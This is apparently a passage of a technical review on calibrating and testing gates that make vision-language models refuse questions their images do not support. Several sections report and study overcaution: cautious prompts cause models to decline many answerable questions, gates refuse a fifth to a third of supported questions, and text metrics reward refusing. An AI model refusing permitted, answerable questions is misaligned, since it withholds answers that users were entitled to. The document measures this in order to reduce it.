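An operator who tests a single preset threshold and wants 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5% needs 59 accepted cases with no unsupported answers. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of finding no unsupported answers among n accepted cases would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. If one answer is unsupported, the operator needs 93 cases in total. A 2.5% limit requires 119 cases with no unsupported answers. Choosing among 17 thresholds, the number in one of Xu and colleagues' searches, raises the requirement for a 5% limit from 59 to 114. These counts include only accepted cases, so an operator whose gate accepts half of its requests has to label about twice as many.

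The guarantee assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the calibration data and that the calibration cases are independent. To keep the cases independent, Xu and colleagues used only one statement per image in their certified tests. A new scanner or a redesigned upload form could invalidate the guarantee even if the software stays the same. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a more modest approach that sets thresholds on held-out data but offers no formal guarantee when the data change.

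The guarantee also covers only average risk, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out. Suppose a system answers 90 questions with a risk of 0.5% each and 10 with a risk of 20% each. The average is 2.45%, so the system meets a 2.5% limit, but the cost rule would send those 10 questions to a reviewer. An operator can use the cost rule to decide individual questions and the guarantee to check the answered questions as a whole.

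Strict limits can leave few questions answered. Xu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 statements that an object was in a photograph. Their score was the drop in the statement's log-likelihood when they replaced the photograph with a black image. They also tried a second look, in which the system zoomed in on parts of the picture. The table gives the share of statements the system accepted, with 90% confidence for the first two rows:

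| Method | Risk limit 5% | Risk limit 10% | Risk limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 14% | 23% | 28% |
| Second look at borderline cases, new threshold | 6% | 32% | 42% |
| Second look, old threshold | 47% | 60% | 80% |

The last row broke the risk limit in all 300 random splits of the data, although its results look best. The system kept the highest score from several views, which raised the scores of false statements as well as true ones, so the old threshold let too many false statements through. With a new threshold, the second look helped at the 10% and 20% limits. At 5% it did worse than one look, because choosing among more options required stricter confidence limits.

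On a similar set of statements, the one-look score had an AUROC of 0.838, close to the 0.825 for IAS in its own test. The tasks differ, but a gate that relies on IAS alone might also have to refuse most questions to meet a strict limit. A better score can greatly reduce these refusals. *IntroConformal* (2026) reports that a score taken from the VLM itself cut abstention from 57% to 25% with LLaVA-1.5 on a set of everyday photographs. The nominal risk limit in that test was 10%, but the guaranteed level was 17%.

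### What HALP and TC-LIA achieve when they refuse

Kogilathota and colleagues report a preliminary study of HALP as a refusal system, which declines a question when the probe's risk score is high enough. They give recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the system would have refused, and precision, the share of refusals that would have prevented a hallucination. Neither figure measures how many good answers the system would withhold, but this can be estimated from the hallucination rates elsewhere in the paper. The estimates below use the last question token at the final layer and assume that the test questions have the same hallucination rate as the full dataset.

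| VLM | Hallucinations without refusal | Hallucinations caught | Questions answered | Hallucinations among answers given | Good answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 12.7% | 80.1% | 81% | 3.1% | 9.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 10.8% | 70.8% | 87% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.8% | 57.0% | 93% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| FastVLM-7B | 9.0% | 25.3% | 85% | 7.9% | 13.9% |

Refusing about a fifth of the questions cuts Molmo's hallucination rate by three quarters. FastVLM's probe leads to almost as many refusals but has little effect on that model's hallucination rate.

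These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same data they used to measure performance. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing thresholds on one part of their data and reporting results on another. The lowest threshold tested in the HALP study was 0.1, and three of the eight models did best there, so an even lower threshold might have suited them better. Kogilathota and colleagues recommend 0.1 to 0.2 for safety-critical uses, but given the hospital's costs and a calibrated score, the system should refuse questions that score above 0.048 when no reviewer is available.

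The results for TC-LIA are easy to misread because the paper uses several denominators. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full system released 899 answers to questions that their images didn't support. The size of that failure depends on what one divides by:

| Denominator | Number of cases | 899 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All test inputs | 15,004 | 6.0% |
| All unsupported inputs | 11,253 | 8.0% |
| Unrelated images, without the black ones | 7,502 | 12.0% |
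| Answers released | 3,698 | 24.3% |

The first figure is the mirage rate in the paper's main results. The last figure matters more to a user who receives an answer, although it would be lower if fewer inputs were unsupported. The system also withheld 952 of the 3,751 supported questions, or about 25%.

Miah and colleagues also measured the share of released answers that were mirages as the system withheld more of its least confident decisions. They tested four VLMs and excluded inputs flagged as blank. With nothing withheld, 24–28% of released answers were mirages. The share fell to 13–17% when the system withheld 20% of decisions (80% coverage), and to 7–12% when it withheld 30%.

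The figures make sense if "coverage" means the share of questions that remain after the system sets aside those it is least sure how to classify. The system then answers only the remaining questions that it classifies as having a related image. Coverage can't mean the share of questions answered, because two thirds of the non-blank questions have an unrelated image, so a system that answered every non-blank question would produce about 67% mirages. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the system would answer about a third of the non-blank questions even at full coverage. The effect on users is clearer from the share of supported questions that receive an answer, which fell from 64–81% at full coverage to 50–63% at 80% coverage.

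### Refusing, asking for another image or trying a stronger model

When the gate withholds a question, the response should depend on the likely cause. TC-LIA returns the same sentence, "I cannot answer based on the given image", for a black frame and for a photograph of the wrong subject. Its checks already distinguish these cases, so a system could tell the user which problem it found. The user could then upload the file again after reading "The image appears to be blank", or check which file they chose after reading "The image doesn't seem to match the question".

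The message should allow for the system being wrong. The pixel check flagged 120 real images as blank across the full benchmark, and 40 of them were the right image for their question. Most were low-contrast pictures, such as micrographs and scanned pages. Someone who has uploaded a faint but readable micrograph needs a way to tell the system that the image is correct.

Kogilathota and colleagues suggest, but don't test, using HALP's score to send high-risk questions to a stronger VLM or one with additional tools. A stronger model is useful when the image contains the evidence but the first model may misread it. It can't supply evidence that the image lacks, and it may still answer. In the TC-LIA benchmark, telling Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the image as well as answer cut the share of unsupported questions it accepted from about 76% to 15%. If the gate flags possible missing evidence, the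 system should have the stronger model assess the image before asking it for an answer.

Asking the user for another image makes sense when the evidence is cropped, blurred or hidden, but VLMs rarely do this unprompted. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on images that become clearer if the user helps, such as an image of an object hidden behind blocks. At each step, the model could name the object, abstain or request a change, such as moving the blocks. A valid request brought up the next image in the sequence.

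The models eventually gave the right answer in about 17.5% of cases, compared with 79.8% when they received the clear image from the start. GPT-5.2 made only 0.2 requests per case on average. The scores are low partly because the researchers removed cases that the models often answered correctly at the first step. But the models did no better when they could reply freely. Among the open models in that test's main results, 0.9% to 10.7% of replies included a useful request, depending on the model.

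Some models request help often without recognising what would help. De Min and colleagues replaced the valid requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna chose an irrelevant request 49% of the time, compared with 37% when the requests were valid. Adding a hint to the prompt, such as that moving the object might reveal what is behind it, raised the average number of requests by 1.9 but accuracy by only 8.3 percentage points. In 16% of cases, the models kept making requests until they ran out of steps.

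Training with reinforcement learning helped more. The researchers gave the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a smaller reward for a valid request and nothing for other responses. When the reward for valid requests was 0.5, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B rose from 11.0% to 37.4%, with 0.9 requests per case. At that setting, answering has a higher expected reward than making a valid request only if the model's chance of being right is above 50%. When the researchers raised the reward for valid requests to 1, a valid request was always rewarded at least as much as an answer, and the model made 15.1 requests per case.

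An operator who can't retrain the VLM can have the gate's software ask for the image instead. The software should also limit the number of attempts, because each new image is another chance for an unsupported pair to pass. TC-LIA without a VLM accepts about 15% of unrelated images. If a user tries three and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Xu and colleagues found the same problem with repeated views, and the solution is also to calibrate the threshold on complete sequences of attempts.

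### Sending cases to a person

Of these responses, only human review can settle a doubtful case without relying on the user or another automated judgement, but reviewers' time is limited. If a hospital receives 1,000 questions a day and 12% fall in the review range, reviewers have 120 cases a day, which take ten hours at five minutes each.

When the queue is too long, the operator can raise the cost of a review in the cost rule to account for the delay. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 narrows the range of risks sent for review from 2.5–50% to 4.5–10%. Above about 0.95, no case is worth reviewing.

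Review reduces expected loss most when answering and refusing have about the same expected loss, which in this example is at a risk of 4.8%. Reviewing a case with a 5% risk reduces expected loss by 0.45 compared with the next best action, while reviewing one with a 40% risk reduces it by only 0.1. The cases with the highest risk shouldn't necessarily be reviewed first, because refusing them already has a low expected loss.

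The reviewer needs the question, the original image at full resolution and the reason the gate withheld the answer. In a hospital, the screen should also show the patient identifiers from the request next to those from the image file. It is safer to hide the VLM's draft until the reviewer has decided whether the image supports an answer, because a fluent draft could make the reviewer less likely to question the image.

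Reviewers' decisions can also serve as new calibration data, but they cover only the middle of the risk range. The operator still has to check a random sample of answered questions to find unsupported answers that the gate released. Checking a sample of refused questions will reveal false refusals.

The cost rule so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they approve 10% of the unsupported cases they receive, the cost of a review becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 20p, or 0.5 + 2p, and the review range changes from 2.5–50% to about 2.8–16.7%. Cases between about 16.7% and 50%, which would otherwise go to a reviewer, are now better refused.

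Miah and colleagues propose using their detector to trigger abstention or human review when the visual evidence is missing or mismatched. Their main measures, which include accuracy, mirage rate and answer quality, evaluate only the automated system, not how many mistakes reviewers would catch. An operator can test the reviewers before relying on them by adding cases with known mismatches to the review queue and counting how many they approve.

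## Testing for false refusals and for failure on new data

An operator needs two error rates to compare gates: the share of unsupported questions that each gate lets through, and the share of supported questions that it refuses. Published results often give neither. Miah and colleagues mainly report accuracy and a mirage rate. Both are shares of all inputs, so they depend on the proportion of the benchmark's inputs that are unsupported.

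### Recovering the two error rates

Three quarters of the inputs in the TC-LIA benchmark are unsupported, so multiplying the mirage rate by 4/3 gives the share of unsupported inputs that pass. TC-LIA without a VLM has a mirage rate of 7.5%, so it passes 10% of unsupported inputs. If it passed the same 10% on data with only 2% unsupported inputs, its mirage rate would fall to 0.2% without any improvement in detection.

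False refusals take another step. Accuracy here covers three labels (related, unrelated and blank), so an error can be a mirage, a refusal of a supported question, or a harmless confusion between "unrelated" and "blank", since the system refuses in both cases. Subtracting the mirages from the errors gives an upper limit:

false-refusal rate ≤ (1 − accuracy − mirage rate) / share of inputs that are supported.

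For TC-LIA alone, this is (1 − 0.835 − 0.075)/0.25, or 36%. That is slightly above the earlier estimate of 35%, because the formula counts the few harmless confusions as refusals.

Miah and colleagues report false refusals directly for the full system, which adds the VLM's own label for the image and a trained classifier. This system refused between 19.3% and 36.5% of supported questions, depending on the VLM. The table compares it with some of the same VLMs when they label images without any other check. Figures marked "up to" are upper limits from the formula.

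| System | Accuracy | Mirage rate | Unsupported inputs let through | Supported questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-LIA without a VLM | 83.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | up to 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B's own label | 88.7% | 9.9% | 13.2% | up to 5.6% |
| Full system with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.4% | 6.4% | 8.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's own label | 87.8% | 11.5% | 15.3% | up to 2.8% |
| Full system with Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 20.6% |
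| GPT-5.4's own label | 81.9% | 17.7% | 23.6% | up to 1.6% |
| Full system with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 26.8% |
| Full system with BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 84.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 36.5% |

With Claude Opus 4.8, the full system nearly halves the share of unsupported inputs that pass. But it refuses a fifth of the supported questions, compared with at most about 3% when Claude labels the images by itself. Accuracy hardly changes, because the benchmark has three unsupported inputs for every supported one, so false refusals have little effect on it. With BLIP2, the weakest VLM in the test, the full system refuses slightly more supported questions than TC-LIA does without any VLM.

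Miah and colleagues give an example of a false refusal. Asked whether a scan showed airspace consolidation on the left side, Gemma3-4B labelled the correct image "related" and answered yes, but the full system withheld the answer.

### When few questions are unsupported

Most systems receive a far smaller share of unsupported questions than the benchmark contains. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 requests, of which 2% are unsupported, and TC-LIA makes errors at the same rates as before. It would refuse about 180 of the 200 unsupported requests, but also up to about 3,500 of the 9,800 supported ones. With 3,500 false refusals, only about 5% of all refusals would be correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

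The hospital would choose a more lenient threshold. The results above don't include one, but Miah and colleagues report enough about the scores to estimate its effect. Excluding blank images, the average IAS of related pairs is 1.38 standard deviations above that of unrelated pairs. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that lets through 15% of unrelated images, as TC-LIA's does, would refuse about 36% of supported questions, which is close to the measured result.

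The table uses that approximation for other thresholds. The mix of unsupported inputs is the same as in the benchmark, where one third are blank, and the pixel check is assumed to stop all the blank images. The penalty is 20 points for an unsupported answer and 1 for a false refusal, as in the earlier hospital example.

| Threshold | Supported questions refused | Unsupported questions let through | Refusals that are correct | Total penalty |
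|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the benchmark | 3,528 (36%) | 20 | 5% | 3,928 |
| Refuses 10% of supported questions | 980 | 61 | 12% | 2,200 |
| Refuses 5% | 490 | 81 | 20% | 2,110 |
| Refuses 2% | 196 | 100 | 34% | 2,196 |
| No gate | 0 | 200 | – | 4,000 |

At its benchmark threshold, the gate is barely better than no gate. Reducing false refusals to 5% cuts the penalty almost in half, but the gate then misses 81 of the 200 unsupported requests. More than half of the 119 it stops are blank images, which the pixel check alone catches. By the same calculation, using Claude Opus 4.8's own labels would let through about 31 unsupported requests and refuse at most 274 supported ones, for a penalty of up to 894. That comparison excludes the cost of running the model and assumes that the benchmark's unsupported images resemble the hospital's.

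A trained classifier needs a similar correction. With the blank images removed, the benchmark has two unrelated images for every supported one, while in the hospital example supported images outnumber unrelated ones by about 73 to 1. The odds of support are therefore about 147 times higher in the hospital. If a classifier is well calibrated on the benchmark, a request it rates as 50% likely to be supported would have a 99% chance of being supported in the hospital. Given the hospital's penalties, the system should answer whenever the classifier's uncorrected rating is above about 12%.

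### Measures that reward refusing

A model can have a low mirage rate because it refuses too often. When Phi-3.5-Vision labelled its own images, its mirage rate was 8.9%, below Claude Opus 4.8's 11.5%, but its accuracy was only 47.7%. Miah and colleagues found that it labelled nearly every input "unrelated". A model that gave every input that label would have a mirage rate of zero and an accuracy of 50%, because half the inputs are unrelated pictures.

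The two figures also imply that Phi-3.5-Vision refused many supported questions. Its errors other than mirages make up 43.4% of all inputs. Mislabelling black images as unrelated could explain at most 25 points of that. If the model rarely called an unrelated picture blank, the other 18.4 points are refusals of supported questions, which means it refused about 74% of those questions.

Text-similarity scores can mislead in the same way. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with reference texts. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, adding the full system raised average BLEU from 0.074 to 0.628. The average gives equal weight to three kinds of input:

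| Input | BLEU without the system | BLEU with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Related image | 0.180 | 0.007 |
| Unrelated image | 0.024 | 0.876 |
| Black image | 0.018 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.074 | 0.628 |

For unrelated and black images, the reference answers are six standard refusal phrases, and the system uses the same words every time it refuses. All the improvement comes from matching those phrases. A system that refused every question would score 1 on both kinds of unsupported input and at least 0.667 on average, which is higher than the full system's average with any of the 14 VLMs.

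The score for related images fell by 96%, far more than refusing to answer for a fifth of them could explain. The full system also gives the VLM a different prompt, which may be responsible, since the original prompt asked for answers without explanation and the new one didn't. Longer answers, even correct ones, share fewer word sequences with short reference answers.

BERTScore, by contrast, gives high scores to invented answers. It compares meaning using a language model's word vectors. When Miah and colleagues compared invented answers about black images with the refusal phrases, the answers scored between 0.84 and 0.88, so BERTScore can't show whether a gate works. They acknowledge that the gains in average text scores reflect refusals. An operator should measure answer quality only on supported questions that the system answered, and report refusals separately.

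### Refusals caused by a cautious prompt

Even without a gate, a VLM can refuse valid questions because of its prompt. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave three VLMs the same images and questions under two prompts. The default prompt asked for a concise answer. The cautious prompt instructed the model to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible, and gave it a sentence to use when declining. They call this instruction a safety constraint, although it concerns unsupported claims, not dangerous requests.

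They sampled 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. VQA-v2 and GQA ask about everyday photographs, and POPE asks whether a particular object is present. These are the shares of questions that each model declined under the default and cautious prompts:

| Model | VQA-v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
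| Phi-3-Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

Some of these refusals are clearly unnecessary. For example, when asked whether an image contained a fork, Qwen3-VL answered "Yes" under the default prompt and "Not visible" under the cautious one.

The rates may be too high, though, because the researchers counted any response that contained a phrase such as "not visible" or "unclear". In another example, Qwen3-VL was asked whether there was a car in the image, and its response changed from "No" to "Not visible". Those two responses may mean the same thing when the question is whether an object is present, which could explain part of the 56% on POPE.

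Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models still use the image when they refuse to answer. Their evidence is that heavily blurring the image changes the score of the first word of the response. But when a model refuses, that word is part of the refusal. The test therefore shows only that the image affects the refusal, which is weaker than showing that the model has the right answer.

They also suppressed refusal by calculating the average difference between the models' hidden states for abstentions and answers, then subtracting it from the hidden states during generation. For Qwen3-VL on VQA-v2, abstentions fell from 32% to 9%. Most of the added answers were right, since correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and incorrect ones from 5% to 10%.

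The results were less encouraging on the other two benchmarks. On GQA, correct answers rose by 10 points and incorrect ones by 13. On POPE, the increases were 27 and 30 points, no better than guessing between yes and no. The intervention may have made some answers worse, but many refusals seem to have replaced answers that the model would have got wrong. In a test of a support gate, these should still count as false refusals if the image contains the evidence, though an operator who cares mainly about correct answers would mind them less.

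An operator can't easily identify needless refusals from the model's uncertainty about its next word. Gupta and Chakraborty found similar uncertainty for answered and declined questions.

The same kind of instruction also increases refusals on questions that really are unanswerable. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, telling models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised their refusal rates by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and where the instruction appeared. InternVL3-8B's refusal rate was 8.1 points higher when the instruction came before the question, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's was 14.9 points higher when it came after.

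A model's overall refusal rate can stay nearly the same even when its responses to many questions change. Moving an instruction about harmful requests to the other side of the question changed InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by only 2.9 points, but the model switched between answering and refusing on about 20% of questions. Any edit to the prompt therefore calls for a new test on both supported and unsupported questions.

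### Leaving a domain out of training

To test their full system on unfamiliar data, Miah and colleagues trained its classifier on nine of the benchmark's ten domains and tested it on the tenth. GPT-5.4 supplied the VLM's label. The last two columns below show the results as error rates, again assuming that the pixel check stops every black image. The false-refusal rates are upper limits, except in the last row.

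| Domain left out | Accuracy | Mirage rate | Real unrelated images let through | Supported questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVQA | 73.4% | 24.4% | 49% | up to 9% |
| PathVQA | 75.4% | 8.4% | 17% | up to 65% |
| Chest VQA | 77.1% | 7.9% | 16% | up to 60% |
| DocVQA | 84.1% | 4.3% | 9% | up to 46% |
| MicroVQA | 85.9% | 10.5% | 21% | up to 14% |
| MedXpertQA | 89.6% | 2.3% | 5% | up to 32% |
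| TextVQA | 90.4% | 2.7% | 5% | up to 28% |
| MMMU-Pro | 94.6% | 2.5% | 5% | up to 12% |
| InfoVQA | 94.9% | 3.1% | 6% | up to 8% |
| Video-MMMU | 95.5% | 2.4% | 5% | up to 8% |
| None | 86.1% | 6.8% | 14% | 27% |

The three worst domains have similar accuracy but fail in different ways. On ReXVQA's chest X-rays, the system accepts about half of the unrelated images. On PathVQA and Chest VQA, the mirage rate looks ordinary, but the system may refuse around 60% of supported questions. An operator who monitored only the mirage rate would notice the ReXVQA failure but miss the other two.

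Including a similar domain in the training data may not help. The classifier failed on ReXVQA even though it was trained on examples from Chest VQA, another radiology dataset. Miah and colleagues attribute the failure to ReXVQA's close-up X-rays, which differ from the images in the other nine domains.

Unfamiliar images are only part of the explanation. In the main test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the system accepted 266 of the 400 same-domain swaps from ReXVQA, even though its training data included that dataset. Those errors alone produce a mirage rate of 16.6% within the domain. Some of these swaps may be mislabeled, since another patient's X-ray can often answer the question.

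In that test, the system accepted 20% of same-domain swaps overall, but the rate varied widely by domain. It was 67% for ReXVQA, 40% for Chest VQA, 36% for MicroVQA, 22% for PathVQA and about 5% across the other six domains. The system accepted 4% of swaps that used an image from another domain.

The full model's 86.1% accuracy is an average over all ten domains, some of which were easy to begin with. Miah and colleagues take some encouragement from the five left-out domains where accuracy was higher, but those may have been easy ones. Comparing accuracy on each domain with and without its own training examples would show more clearly how much the system loses on new data.

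The gate can also fail at a new site without a change in AUROC. Suppose it refuses 5% of supported questions, and a new scanner lowers every score by half a standard deviation. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But if the scores follow a bell curve, false refusals at the old threshold rise to about 13%, so the operator has to test the threshold as well as the score.

Replacing the VLM also requires testing. A classifier trained with InternVL2-8B had an average mirage rate of 6.3% with 13 other VLMs, while one trained with Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a rate of 13.2%.

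There is less evidence that probes work on new data. Kogilathota and colleagues trained and validated HALP on questions from the same six benchmarks, so its AUROCs don't show how it would perform on other benchmarks. Yao and colleagues' probes, which detect errors in reading text, did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on.

### Changes in image quality and language

Even the simple pixel check can fail when the images change. On the benchmark, it flags an image as blank almost exactly when the standard deviation of its grey levels is 10.78 or less, or when the variation between its patches is very low. The typical real image that passed had a standard deviation of 51.1, so it would have to lose about four fifths of its contrast before it risked being flagged. But an image at 20 would fall to 10 if a poor scan halved its contrast, and the system would reject it.

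The false alarms are concentrated in two domains. The check flagged 52 of the 1,500 real images in the microscopy records (3.5%) and 24 of the 1,500 in DocVQA (1.6%), compared with 0.4% in the other eight domains. If a laboratory sent 1,000 similar micrographs a day, the check would wrongly reject about 35 of them as blank.

An operator can measure the effect of image quality by gradually blurring, darkening or compressing the images in supported pairs. People mark the point in each series of degraded images where they can no longer answer the question. Refusals before that point are false refusals, and answers after it are false acceptances. A gate that refuses every slightly blurred image would catch all the illegible ones but make many false refusals.

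None of the results above are broken down by language, so the error rates may not hold outside English. To test this, an operator can have people translate a set of questions while keeping the images and labels unchanged. Any difference in the gate's decisions must then come from the language or the wording. Rewording the original questions in the same language shows how much the decisions vary with wording alone.

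These tests cover accidental failures, but someone who can choose the image or edit the question may be able to deliberately find inputs that pass the gate.

### A test protocol

The following protocol assumes a test set with checked labels, built from the operator's own data.

1. Fix the VLM version, prompt, image processing, gate and threshold before opening the test data. Run the complete system, because a VLM can refuse a question that the gate has allowed. Changing any of these parts requires another test.

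2. Have people judge whether each response answers the question. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* found that training a model to refuse can produce responses that mix a refusal with an attempted answer. Count those as answers, because the user still receives an unsupported claim. Check a sample by hand if a keyword list or another model does the sorting.

3. Report four counts: supported questions answered and refused, and unsupported questions answered and refused. Readers can calculate any other rate from these. For a system that also sends cases to reviewers, count those separately.

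4. Estimate how common unsupported questions are in live use from a random sample. If 60 out of 3,000 requests are unsupported, the rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 2.5%. Use it to calculate how many unsupported answers and false refusals to expect per 10,000 requests, and what share of refusals will be correct.

5. Compare the gate with the pixel check alone and with the VLM's own label, on the same cases. Adjust the thresholds on separate data so that the methods refuse the same share of supported questions, such as 5%, then compare how many unsupported ones each lets through. A method that returns only a label has no threshold to adjust, so match the other methods to its false-refusal rate instead.

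6. Break down both error rates by type of failure, data source, scanner or camera, image quality, question type and language. For medical images, add body part and patient group. Give the number of cases in each group, including the small ones, and name the worst one.

7. Test on a source that played no part in training or threshold selection, such as another hospital. Report the results first with the original threshold, then with a threshold fitted to some of the new site's data and tested on the rest. If the second result is much better, the score still works and the threshold needs local adjustment. If both are poor, the gate lacks the information it needs at that site.

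8. Calculate 95% intervals by resampling whole patients, or whole images where there are no patients. Draw the same number of patients at random, allowing repeats, and keep every question that belongs to each one. Recalculate both error rates and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. To compare two gates, use the same draw for both and calculate the difference each time.

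Step 8 matters because errors on the same image tend to occur together. Suppose a gate refuses 20% of 1,000 supported questions. If the questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2.5 points either way. With five questions on each of 200 images and a correlation of 0.5 between errors on the same image, it widens to about 4.3 points either way.

Miah and colleagues resampled within each domain and obtained a narrow AUROC interval of 0.875 to 0.885 for IAS with the pixel check. The interval reflects chance variation within the ten datasets but not how performance changes on a new one. When they left out one domain at a time, accuracy ranged from 73.4% to 95.5%. An operator with data from several sites should therefore report each site's result next to the pooled interval.
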